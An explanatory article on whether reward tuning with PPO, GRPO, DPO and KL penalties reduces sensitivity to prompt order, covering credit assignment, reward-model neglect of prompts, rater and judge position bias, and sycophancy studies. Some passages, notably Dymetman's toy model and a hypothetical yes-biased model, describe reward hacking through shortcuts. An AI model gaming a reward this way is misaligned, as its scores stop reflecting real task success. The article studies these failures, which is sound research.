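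Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead divided the final reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention to each one. This made training faster and more stable in their experiments, but when Li and colleagues tried the method on general questions, it did worse than ordinary PPO. Attention may be a poor measure of how much each token contributed to the reward. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) proposes dividing the advantage according to how much the update at each position would improve the reward.

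### Do the later tokens matter?

Scores for whole responses sometimes depend mostly on the beginning. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses that people or models had ranked, cut off the ends, and used what was left to train reward models. They also used the shortened pairs for Direct Preference Optimization, which tunes a language model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for one set of pairs. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's response to a standard one, adjusted for length.

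| Share of each response kept | Reward model accuracy (%) | Tuned model's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 24.90 |
| 50% | 75.88 | 25.19 |
| 40% | 76.35 | 24.85 |
| 33% | 70.00 | 23.51 |
| 25% | 69.92 | 21.13 |

The first 40% of each response was about as useful as the whole response, but with only the first quarter, the tuned model did no better than its win rate of 21.45% before tuning. These results are averages, and the effect differed widely between tasks. With 40% of each response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat.

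Qi and colleagues illustrate their finding with two answers to the question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Each answer gives its conclusion in the first sentence, so a reader can rank them from that sentence alone. If both opened with "Let me check" and differed only in the last line, the first 40% of each would be of little use for ranking them. The finding therefore depends partly on whether the responses in the data put the answer before the reasoning.

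They also compared a tuned model with the model it started from, and found that the two models' token probabilities differed most near the beginning of the response. They warn that tuning may improve only the first few tokens. The differences may instead be largest there because the opening determines much of what follows. In the library example, training could raise accuracy from 75% to almost 90% by changing only the probabilities in the opening. Large early differences alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

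### Two answers in one response

Suppose the library prompt also gives the Saturday opening hours and asks for both totals, Sunday's first. If calculating Sunday's total carefully makes the model more likely to calculate Saturday's carefully, a whole-response reward credits the first answer for helping with the second. Rewarding each answer only for its own result would not. A whole-response reward can also discourage the model from copying the first total into the second answer when the two differ.

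But giving one score for two answers can also assign credit badly. Suppose each right answer earns 1 point, and the model gets Sunday right in 90% of its responses and Saturday in 60%. The average reward is 1.5. A response with the right total for Sunday and the wrong one for Saturday earns 1, so its advantage is −0.5, and training makes everything in the response less likely, including the correct Sunday answer. A response with the opposite mistake also earns 1 and gets the same advantage. These errors tend to average out over many responses, but they slow training.

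*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that must pass several automatic checks. An existing method, GDPO, standardizes each reward using that reward's own average and standard deviation, then adds the results. In the library example, this gives −0.89 to the response with only Sunday right and −2.18 to the one with only Saturday right, because mistakes about Sunday are rarer. However, every token in a response still gets the same total.

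Zhai and colleagues also divide each reward among the tokens. They run the model over its finished response with and without the information that one check uses, such as the correct answer, and measure how much its predictions change at each token. Tokens with larger changes get a larger share of that check's advantage. On a set of database-query tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with their method. This modest improvement suggests that a shared score wastes some information.

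All these methods can teach the model to answer this prompt better, including by using its first answer in its second, but only when the Sunday question comes first.

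## Should a whole-response reward make answers independent of the order of the prompt?

A whole-response reward can teach a model to answer one prompt well, but an order effect is a difference between its answers to two. Five premises together would guarantee that reward tuning removes it:

1. The reward for a response doesn't depend on the order of the prompt.
2. One answer earns more than any other.
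3. Training covers both orders, or what the model learns from one order carries over to the other.
4. Training reaches the highest possible average reward.
5. The network is able to work out the best answer in either order.

If all five premises are true, the model always gives the best answer in both orders, so the order effect is zero. If an order effect remains after reward tuning, then at least one premise must be false.

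### Two orders are two prompts

Reward tuning maximises an average over prompts. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes the objective in a standard form:

Objective = average over prompts *x* of [average reward for responses to *x* − β × KL(*x*)]

KL(*x*) measures how far tuning has moved the model's probabilities after prompt *x*, and β sets the price of that movement.

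The objective has a separate term for each prompt, containing only the probabilities of responses to that prompt. The premise-first and question-first versions are different prompts, so nothing in the objective compares the two orders.

Suppose there is no penalty, both orders are equally common in training, and a right answer earns 1. A model that is right 95% of the time with the premise first and 65% with the question first has an average reward of 0.80 and an order effect of 30 points. A model that is right 80% of the time in both orders has the same average reward and no order effect. A model with accuracies of 99% and 70% has a higher average reward, 0.845, despite an order effect of 29 points. Only the maximum average reward requires equal accuracy in the two orders, because each must separately reach 100%.

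### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the best possible model usually doesn't have a perfect score. Its probabilities follow from a short calculation for a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the starting probability of response *y*, π(*y*) its probability after tuning, and *R*(*y*) its reward. The quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a constant that it adds to the calculation and later eliminates. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives:

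*R*(*y*) − β [log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *R*(*y*)/β + a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials then gives the optimum:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that no other set of probabilities does as well. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it.

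*Z* cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

log(π\*(yes)/π\*(no)) = log(π₀(yes)/π₀(no)) + (*R*(yes) − *R*(no))/β

Here "yes" and "no" stand for all the responses that give each answer, assuming that responses with the same answer earn the same reward. If every response gives one answer or the other, the left-hand side is the log-odds of "yes" after tuning. If the correct answer, "yes", earns 1 and "no" earns 0, tuning adds 1/β to the log-odds, whatever their starting value.

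The log-odds of the right answer therefore rise by the same amount for both orders of the prompt, and the difference between them doesn't change. The table illustrates this with invented starting probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 for the right answer.

| | Premise-first | Question-first | Gap (points) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.900 | 0.600 | 30.0 | 1.79 |
| β = 1 | 0.961 | 0.803 | 15.8 | 1.79 |
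| β = 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.917 | 6.8 | 1.79 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.0 | 1.79 |

At β = 0.5, for example, tuning multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.39. The premise-first odds rise from 9 to 66.5, and the question-first odds from 1.5 to 11.1. The probabilities after tuning are therefore 0.985 and 0.917.

Tuning at β = 0.5 shrinks the order effect from 30 percentage points to about 7, and most users would see the same answer in both orders. But the ratio between the two error rates rises. Before tuning, the question-first prompt produced four times as many wrong answers as the premise-first prompt (40% against 10%). After tuning, it produces 5.6 times as many (8.3% against 1.5%).

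The gap in probability can also grow. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time with the premise first and 1% with the question first. At β = 0.5, these figures rise to 45% and 7%, which widens the gap from 9 points to 38. The formula therefore predicts smaller order effects on questions that the model already answers fairly well, but it can predict larger ones on questions that the model rarely gets right.

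A single value of β can't bring both orders to the same accuracy. Dymetman calculates that a model that starts at 50% needs a β of 0.45 to reach 90%, while one that starts at 10% needs 0.23. In the library example, the question-first prompt would need a β of about 0.26 to reach the 0.985 that the premise-first prompt reaches with a β of 0.5. Developers normally set one β for all prompts, and nothing in the objective lowers it for the order that started with lower accuracy.

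### When two answers earn the same reward

On a question of opinion, such as whether the village library should open on Sundays, two opposite answers can earn the same reward. The reward term in the formula is then zero, and tuning doesn't change the odds. If the model argued for Sunday opening 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other before tuning, both rates and the 30-point gap remain the same afterward.

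No choice of β changes this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the variety of a model's answers. Lowering β does not make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Dymetman points out that the reward is the same however the model divides its probability between two equally good answers. The order effect would then depend on the initial model and on chance during training.

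Exact ties are probably rare when a reward model produces the scores, and even a tiny difference can matter. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a difference in reward has an exponential effect on the ratio between two responses' probabilities. With a β of 0.001, a response that scores just 0.01 more than another gains 10 in log-odds, enough to raise 60% to more than 99.99%. If the reward model consistently scores answers in favor of Sunday opening slightly higher, a weak penalty could therefore make those answers almost certain in both orders. This would nearly eliminate the order effect, but the model would almost never answer against opening.

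### Which order does training change more?

The formula describes the end point of training, but real training may stop before reaching it or proceed in a way that narrows the gap further. The best reason to expect a narrower gap is that training changes the model most on prompts it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of the *G* responses in a group are right, the update equals:

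σ × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong responses)

σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

The bracket sets the direction, towards the right responses and away from the wrong ones. σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 when four responses are right, 0.33 when seven are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

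In the library example, GRPO favours the harder order, which puts the question first. With the premise first, the model has a 90% chance of a right answer, so 43% of groups of eight contain only right answers and have no effect. With the question first, the chance is 60%, and fewer than 2% of groups are all right or all wrong. In very large groups, the standard deviation of the rewards (σ) would be about 0.30 for the premise-first prompt and 0.49 for the question-first prompt, so GRPO would push the question-first prompt about 1.6 times as hard.

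Over many updates, this could reduce even the gap in log-odds. In an idealised case, training can adjust the log-odds for each order separately, with large groups and no KL penalty. When the question-first probability has risen from 0.60 to 0.969 in this case, the premise-first probability has risen only from 0.90 to 0.984, and the gap in log-odds has fallen from 1.79 to 0.67. In a real model, training cannot adjust the two log-odds separately, because every prompt uses the same parameters.

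Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises, from the probability *p* of a right answer to 2 arcsin √*p*, which gives extra weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates. Dymetman's treatment of GRPO as maximising average reward minus a KL penalty is therefore only approximately right, and GRPO may not settle at exactly the figures in the earlier table, even with ample training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, does have average reward as its objective.

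The harder order can also be too hard for the model to learn from. If the model is right only 2% of the time with the question first, 85% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer. Such groups provide no learning signal under GRPO, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same is true of several other common methods. If the model is right half of the time with the premise first, training improves that order faster, and the gap between the two orders widens at first.

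*AutoScaffold* (2026) addresses this problem by adding help to hard prompts during training. Its analysis shows that too much help also removes the signal, because every response is then right. Putting the premise first could be one form of this help, but success on the easier prompt wouldn't guarantee success on the harder one.

Larger groups are another remedy, but they require generating more responses. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses to provide 95% of the signal of a very large group, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. On many problems, then, an update on at least one order of the prompt could have no effect on the model.

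### If training contains only one order

All of this assumes that the harder order appears in the training data, but instruction data usually puts the premise first. Suppose a developer trains only on premise-first prompts with a β of 0.5, and nothing the model learns carries over to question-first prompts. The premise-first probability rises from 0.90 to 0.985, the question-first probability stays at 0.60, and the order effect grows from 30 points to 38.5.

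Some learning will probably carry over from one order to the other, because both use the same parameters. A habit of checking the premise before answering, for example, would help in either order. But a model trained only on prompts that end with the question might also come to rely on that position, which would make its answers to question-first prompts worse.

Including a few question-first prompts may not be enough either. The objective is the average reward over all prompts, so if these make up 1% of training, they get 1% of the weight. A model with limited capacity or training time can raise that average far more by improving slightly on the other 99% than by improving on these.

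### What the network can learn to compute

Reward tuning can change how a model processes the prompt, even though the reward doesn't score the prompt's tokens. The probability of each response token depends on the representations of the tokens before it, so the gradient reaches the parameters that produce those representations. If a question about a library comes before the premise that gives its opening hours, training could teach the model to identify the relevant hours as it processes the premise, because the premise tokens can draw on the question.

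Causal attention still applies after training, so the model has to match the question with the premise at the premise tokens, at the end of the prompt, or in its response.

Ok and Lee offer further evidence that the premise already affects the answer in question-first prompts. They estimated each prompt token's contribution to the prediction by multiplying the token's input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. The premise accounted for 0.797 of the total contribution in premise-first prompts and 0.335 in question-first ones. Such estimates are only a rough guide to cause and effect, but they suggest that training could strengthen an existing connection between premise and answer.

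A whole-response reward can also encourage a model to reason before it answers, especially where reasoning helps most. Suppose immediate answers are right 90% of the time with the premise first and 60% with the question first, while answers after reasoning are right 95% of the time in both orders (again, invented figures). Reasoning adds 5 points with the premise first and 35 with the question first, so the reward encourages it much more in the question-first order. If the model came to reason every time, the gap in accuracy between the two orders would close.

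If the network can't represent the optimum, training may raise the reward in another way. Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols. A sequence is right if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't connect the two ends directly. Nine sequences are right, and under the formula the tuned model should keep their relative probabilities. Instead, as Dymetman weakened the penalty, the model came to repeat a single symbol. At a β of 0.1, it wrote the same sequence 97% of the time.

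The model got an almost perfect score by using a shortcut. A model that has trouble matching the premise to an earlier question could do something similar. If "yes" is right for most of the training questions, the model could get a good average reward in the question-first order by answering "yes" more often, without using the premise any better. It would then fail on the questions where the premise supports "no".

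### Do human raters respond to order?

With an automatic check, the reward depends only on the final answer, so "yes" gets the same reward whether the question or the premise comes first. Human raters may score the two orders differently, because order affects people too.

People labelling the same tweets marked 46.6% of them as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. A model trained on those labels would learn a different boundary for hate speech depending on the order of the questions.

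When raters compare two responses, they may also favour one position on the screen. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model evaluation in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the two options swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and so did the language model rating the same material. Position therefore had only a small effect in that study, and some of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

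Random placement prevents most of the harm from this kind of bias. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A on its merits, but 20% of all raters choose whatever is on the left. If A is always on the left, it wins 76% of the comparisons. If its position is random, it wins 66%. Random placement makes the preference for A look a little weaker than it is, but doesn't favor the response in either position.

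Biases that raters share don't average out in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that raters who work under distressing conditions may prefer different responses than they otherwise would. More ratings would dilute this effect if it varied randomly between raters, but if it pushed most raters in the same direction, averaging would not remove it and it would enter the reward model. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data.

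Their reasoning also applies to the order of the prompt. Everyone who rates responses to a question-first prompt sees the question first, so any effect of that order is shared. A long passage after the question may make raters check the answer against it less carefully. Randomising the positions of the two responses wouldn't help, because both responses follow the same prompt. Raters don't compare a response to one order with a response to the other, so the ratings, like the training objective, lack the comparison that would reveal the effect.

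### When language models do the rating

Developers often use language models as raters because they are cheaper than people. The order of the responses being compared can strongly affect these models' ratings, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found little position bias in 15,000 rankings of responses from five models. A response had between a 17.9% and a 22.4% chance of being ranked best, depending on its position, compared with 20% if position made no difference. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found much more bias when models ranked texts for humour or persuasiveness. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the text it was shown first in last place in 72.5% of cases in one setting, but in only 4% in another.

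Differences in response quality may explain some of this variation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position matters most when the responses are similar in quality and therefore hard to judge. *FiRE* (2026), which tested judges of machine translation, concluded that sensitivity to order was only one reason the judges agreed less with people on hard cases. When the order changed, *FiRE*'s own judge agreed less with people on individual criteria, but its overall decision remained stable.

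Training can also make judges less sensitive to the order of the responses they compare. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tuned a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to predict how preferences divide between two responses, rather than just which one wins. This nearly eliminated the model's strong bias towards one position.

All of these results concern the order of the responses, which developers can randomise or average over. Many reward models avoid the problem by scoring one response at a time, but they still process a prompt whose question and premise come in a fixed order.

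### How much do reward models use the prompt?

A typical reward model is a language model with causal attention. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as processing the prompt and then the response, and converting its representation of the last token into a score. When the question comes before the premise, the question tokens can't draw on the premise in either the reward model or the model it trains. But the response comes after the whole prompt, so the tokens of "Yes, it opens on Sundays" can draw on both the question and the opening hours in the premise. If the reward model uses the prompt, it is therefore in a better position than a model that has to answer immediately.

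Dou and colleagues found that a reward model may not use the prompt much. They trained one with 8 billion parameters on conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies, then deleted more and more of each prompt, starting from the beginning.

| Share of the prompt deleted | Reward model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0 |
| 50% | 71.9 |
| 90% | 68.5 |
| 97% | 61.8 |

These figures somewhat overstate the neglect. Dou and colleagues found that the most relevant part of a conversation in this data is often at the end, so deleting from the beginning removes the least useful text first. Many replies are also better or worse than others regardless of the prompt. But Dou and colleagues also edited some prompts by hand so that a good response no longer fitted. In one case, the score should have fallen but rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

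They then trained a reward model to attend more to the relevant parts of the prompt. A language model tuned with it beat a model tuned in the standard way in 62% of summary comparisons and lost in 29%.

Reward models for mathematics show a similar pattern. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting some of the solution's reasoning. Pairing a solution with the wrong question changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them more still. So the reward models did use the question, mainly to check that it was consistent with the solution. Deleting it may have made so little difference partly because a worked solution usually repeats the question's important facts.

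A reward model that ignored the prompt would meet the requirement that rewards not depend on the prompt's order, but it wouldn't help with the library question. Without the opening hours, it could score "Yes, it opens on Sundays" and "No, it's closed" only on style and background knowledge, and background knowledge favours "no". Tuning could then make the language model's answers less dependent on order by making them wrong in both orders.

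A useful reward model has to respond to changes in a prompt's meaning and ignore changes that preserve it. Early reward models were bad at recognising changes in meaning. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave them pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Given a question and both answers, the reward models scored the right answer higher only 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on a sample of 100, got 82.8%.

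This weakness carried over to the language models tuned with these scores. Shen and colleagues tuned one model with a standard reward model and another with a more consistent one, then asked people to compare the answers to 500 questions. The model tuned with the more consistent rewards gave more useful answers.

Newer reward models respond to what a prompt asks for, but not reliably. *RMGAP* (2026) wrote prompts to suit responses in different styles, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery and an explanation for teenagers. Three recent reward models averaged between 64.7% and 70.0% on its test.

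Reward models can also rank responses differently when the meaning stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered prompts and pairs of responses in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or changing the layout. In the original mathematics pairs, the right solution always had its answer in a box and the wrong one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

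Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Across all the alterations that applied to each type of question, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points on each. When they trained the model to give similar scores to paraphrases, the total drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. This training also helped with alterations it didn't include, but accuracy on the original chat pairs fell to 90.5%.

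Moving a question from one side of a passage to the other is also a change that preserves meaning, and standard training gives a reward model no particular reason to disregard it. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so nothing requires the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" to be the same in both orders. Let *D* be the change in that difference:

*D* = (*R*(yes) − *R*(no), premise-first) − (*R*(yes) − *R*(no), question-first)

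According to the formula for the optimum, tuning changes the gap in log-odds by *D*/β:

Gap after tuning = gap before tuning + *D*/β

With an automatic check, *D* is zero and the original gap remains. Tuning can reduce the gap if *D* has the opposite sign, and enlarges it if *D* has the same sign. The studies above don't measure *D* for a swap of question and premise, but even a small value could matter when β is low. Suppose a model argues for Sunday opening half of the time in both orders, so it has no order effect. Its reward model scores the case for opening 0.05 higher than the case against when the premise comes first, and 0.05 lower when the question comes first. With a β of 0.025, the best possible tuned model argues for opening 88% of the time when the premise comes first and 12% when the question comes first.

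## Are reward-tuned models less sensitive to order in practice?

In theory, reward tuning can shrink an order effect, enlarge it or leave it unchanged, so we need to measure the effect before and after tuning. Ok and Lee compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy was 14.70 points higher with the premise first in the base models and 14.12 points higher in the instruction-tuned ones, so tuning reduced the gap by about 4%.

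This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because instruction tuning can combine imitation with reward. Imitating examples that put the premise first might have widened the gap while the rewards narrowed it. If few of the tuning prompts put the question first, the rewards also had little chance to improve answers to such prompts.

Ok and Lee's test also didn't let the models reason before answering, and rewarding whole responses can encourage such reasoning. If reward tuning taught a model to open with "Let me check" but didn't change its immediate answers, users might see a smaller order effect, but this test would show no change. The nine pairs therefore show only that the tuning these models received made little difference to order effects in immediate answers.

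Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave nine models survey questions with changes in wording that bias people's answers. The models generally didn't react as people do, and those tuned with human feedback were especially unlike people. A model that ignored irrelevant changes completely would also be unlike people, so this result doesn't mean that the tuned models were more sensitive to such changes.

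### One training stage at a time

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, which allow a finer comparison. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 741 checkpoints from 30 open models to study when models learn to give in to a user's opinion. They also measured order effects to check their method.

In one trial, a narrator describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers insert one of the two verdicts as the model's reply. The user then makes a neutral remark and asks again, and the researchers record the probability of each verdict as the model's next word. They run each trial with the verdicts listed in both orders. The order effect is the probability of "wrong" in one order minus its probability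 in the other.

The average effect over 240 such accounts was close to zero, but it would also be zero if reversing the verdicts made "wrong" 50 points more likely for half the accounts and 50 points less likely for the other half. Huang and Cai therefore also report the standard deviation of the effect across accounts. The median among the released models was 0.10, but three models had standard deviations between 0.48 and 0.56.

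One of the three was OLMo-3 7B Instruct, an open chat model. Its standard deviation was 0.31 after imitation tuning, 0.50 after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of responses, and 0.56 in the released model, after a further stage of reinforcement learning. DPO aims for the same optimum as tuning with a reward model and a KL penalty, so it counts as reward tuning, and order mattered more in this model after it than before. In Apertus v1 8B, another of the three, the order effects appeared much earlier, while the model was still learning to predict existing text.

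The table gives the standard deviations for four released OLMo-3 models. "Plain" prompts label the speakers only as "User" and "Assistant" so that base models can follow them. "Chat" prompts use each model's own conversation format. The factual questions ask whether a claim is true or false.

| Model | Moral, plain | Moral, chat | Factual, plain | Factual, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
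| 7B Think | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 32B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 32B Think | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The rise at DPO comes from plain prompts, and the final figure is less than half as large in the chat format that people would normally use. The rise may also partly reflect greater certainty. Suppose a model's log-odds of "wrong" are 0.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, or probabilities of 62% and 38%. If tuning multiplies both log-odds by four, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, and the order effect grows from 24 points to 76. The order of the verdicts still determines which one is more likely, but the model now gives that verdict much more often.

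The 7B Think model has much smaller order effects than the 7B Instruct model, though both started from the same base model, shared an imitation stage, and went through the same kinds of stages. The Think model didn't reason before giving these verdicts, so reasoning can't explain the difference, but the training data might. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that the ranked pairs for Instruct models compare chat responses, while those for Think models contrast a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's. In the 32B models, a different bias, a preference for harmless options, appeared at DPO in the Instruct model but never in the Think model. However, the 32B Instruct model has small order effects, so training on ranked chat responses doesn't always make order matter more.

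Order effects in the 7B models were also smaller on factual questions than on moral ones. The pattern was reversed in Hermes-3 8B, a chat model with a different base. With plain prompts, its standard deviation was 0.50 on factual questions and 0.05 on moral ones.

Other biases have also grown during late training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the total share of bias measured in OLMo-3 7B rose from 35.8% after imitation tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how much cues in the prompt sway models that answer correctly without them. In OLMo-2 models of three sizes, the last stage of reinforcement learning increased this influence by 1.5 to 7.4 points. Two separately tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed by about 15 points, so the choice of training recipe can matter more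 than whether it ends with reinforcement learning. These results are evidence against the idea that reward tuning generally makes models ignore irrelevant features of a prompt, though they don't concern order.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward tuning reduced an order effect in a model that judges writing by comparing two responses. After imitation tuning, the judge favoured the second response. During reinforcement learning, the share of comparisons in which it preferred the first response moved towards 50%. One would expect this if the better response is equally likely to come first or second, because always favouring one position would then lower the reward. But the share still varied as much from one batch of training examples to the next. A share of 50% also doesn't guarantee consistent choices, since a judge could prefer the first response in half of its comparisons and still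 choose a different response whenever the two were swapped.

### Current models on moral questions

Among the strongest models of 2026, some order effects are small. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether the actions in short personal accounts were wrong or acceptable. Nine of the models ran with thinking mode off or at its minimum, but all eleven were instructed to think briefly before giving a verdict. For each account, the researchers collected 21 answers from each model with the verdicts listed in one order and 12 with the order reversed. Models favoured the verdict listed first by 2.1 points. In 82.7% of model-account pairs, all 33 answers were the same.

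The agreement is so high partly because many of the questions are easy for these models. One account describes pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 of its initial answers. A slight preference for the first option can't change an answer that certain. Order mattered more for less certain answers. Listing a model's own verdict first raised its consistency score by 8.7 points. Easy questions may also hide order effects in multiple-choice tests, as Tamba argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*. Tamba's software runs every possible order of the options, because the result of a single shuffle mixes position bias with random variation.

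GPT-5 mini was the main exception. When Huang and Zhang asked it to restate its verdict freely, it favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points. It favoured the last-listed option by 23.3 points when they asked a yes/no question and by 12.9 points when they asked it to choose a lettered option. A developer couldn't correct this by always moving the same option to the front, because the preferred position depends on how the user asks for the answer.

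GPT-6 Astra showed no order effect in the check, but its reasoning can't be switched off. The researchers also included the reasoning behind its first answer when they asked again, so the model's answer may already have been set before they changed the order of the options.

The effects are larger on harder moral questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten commercial models on twenty established dilemmas on topics such as assisted dying. The method separates a preference for a position from a preference for the word "yes" or "no". In the library example, we could ask separately whether the model approves of Sunday opening and whether it opposes it. Let *d* be the probability that the model supports opening when asked the first question, minus the same probability when asked the second. A consistent model has a *d* of 0, and a model that always says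 "no" has a *d* of −1.

Huang measured *d* with the options printed as "yes or no" and as "no or yes", and split the first result into two parts:

*d*(yes first) = position part + word part

Position part = ½ [*d*(yes first) − *d*(no first)]

Word part = ½ [*d*(yes first) + *d*(no first)]

For Claude Haiku 4.5, *d* was −0.74 with "yes" first, of which −0.33 came from position and −0.40 from the word. With "no" first, the position part changes sign, which leaves a *d* of about −0.07. The model therefore strongly tended to say "no" to both questions when "yes" came first, but this tendency almost disappeared on average when "no" came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off improved less, from −0.91 to about −0.49, because most of its bias was towards the word "no".

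The direction of the position effect also varied. On yes/no questions, the two Google models favoured the option printed first, while the Claude models with sizeable effects favoured the last. The same model could favour the opposite position when the options had other labels, such as A and B. Claude Opus 5 showed position, word and label effects with thinking off, and only small effects at maximum reasoning. But Huang found that reasoning generally changed the mix of biases instead of removing them. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one detectable bias, though it wasn't always a position bias.

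### Two versions of the same story

Much larger order effects appear when models compare two pieces of writing. Lech Mazur (@LechMazur, 2026) announced a test of this in April after noticing the problem in everyday use of ChatGPT. Each model compares two lightly edited versions of a story, then compares them again in the opposite order, and it flips if it prefers a different version the second time. The median model flipped in 45% of the pairs for which it made a clear choice both times. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort had the highest rate, 66%. In one example, a story about a midnight bakery, it chose whichever version came first.

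Chance can also cause flips. Suppose a judge ignores order and picks version A with probability *p* each time. It picks a different version the second time with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. GPT-5.4's rate of 66% is therefore hard to explain without an effect of position, but the median rate of 45% could in principle come from judges choosing almost at random.

Averaged over models, the judges picked the version they saw first 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model with this 63% rate and a 45% flip rate would pick whichever version came first in both orders for 35.5% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for only 9.5%. Many models also rated the version they saw first higher, with an average bonus of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large 3 was an outlier in the opposite direction.

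Some of the flips probably still reflect chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan) repeated identical comparisons 50 times with two smaller OpenAI models and found that their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on one question. But *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that judges were highly consistent across repeats of the same comparison, and concluded that random variation didn't explain position bias. The amount of random flipping probably depends on the judge and on how close the two texts are in quality.

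A low flip rate doesn't necessarily make a model a good judge. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate in Mazur's test, 20%, but left nearly half the pairs undecided. Mazur singles out ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as the most consistent models that still decided a good share of the pairs.

Position tends to matter most when the options are similar in quality, and these stories were nearly identical. Order can matter far less when one option is clearly correct. *Maya a1* (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B to classify short texts and rotated the list of categories. The answer changed on 0.9% of 106 questions about sentiment, 2.4% of 82 about types of hardware and none of 58 about support tickets. Accuracy was at least 96.6% on each set, so again order could have changed few answers.

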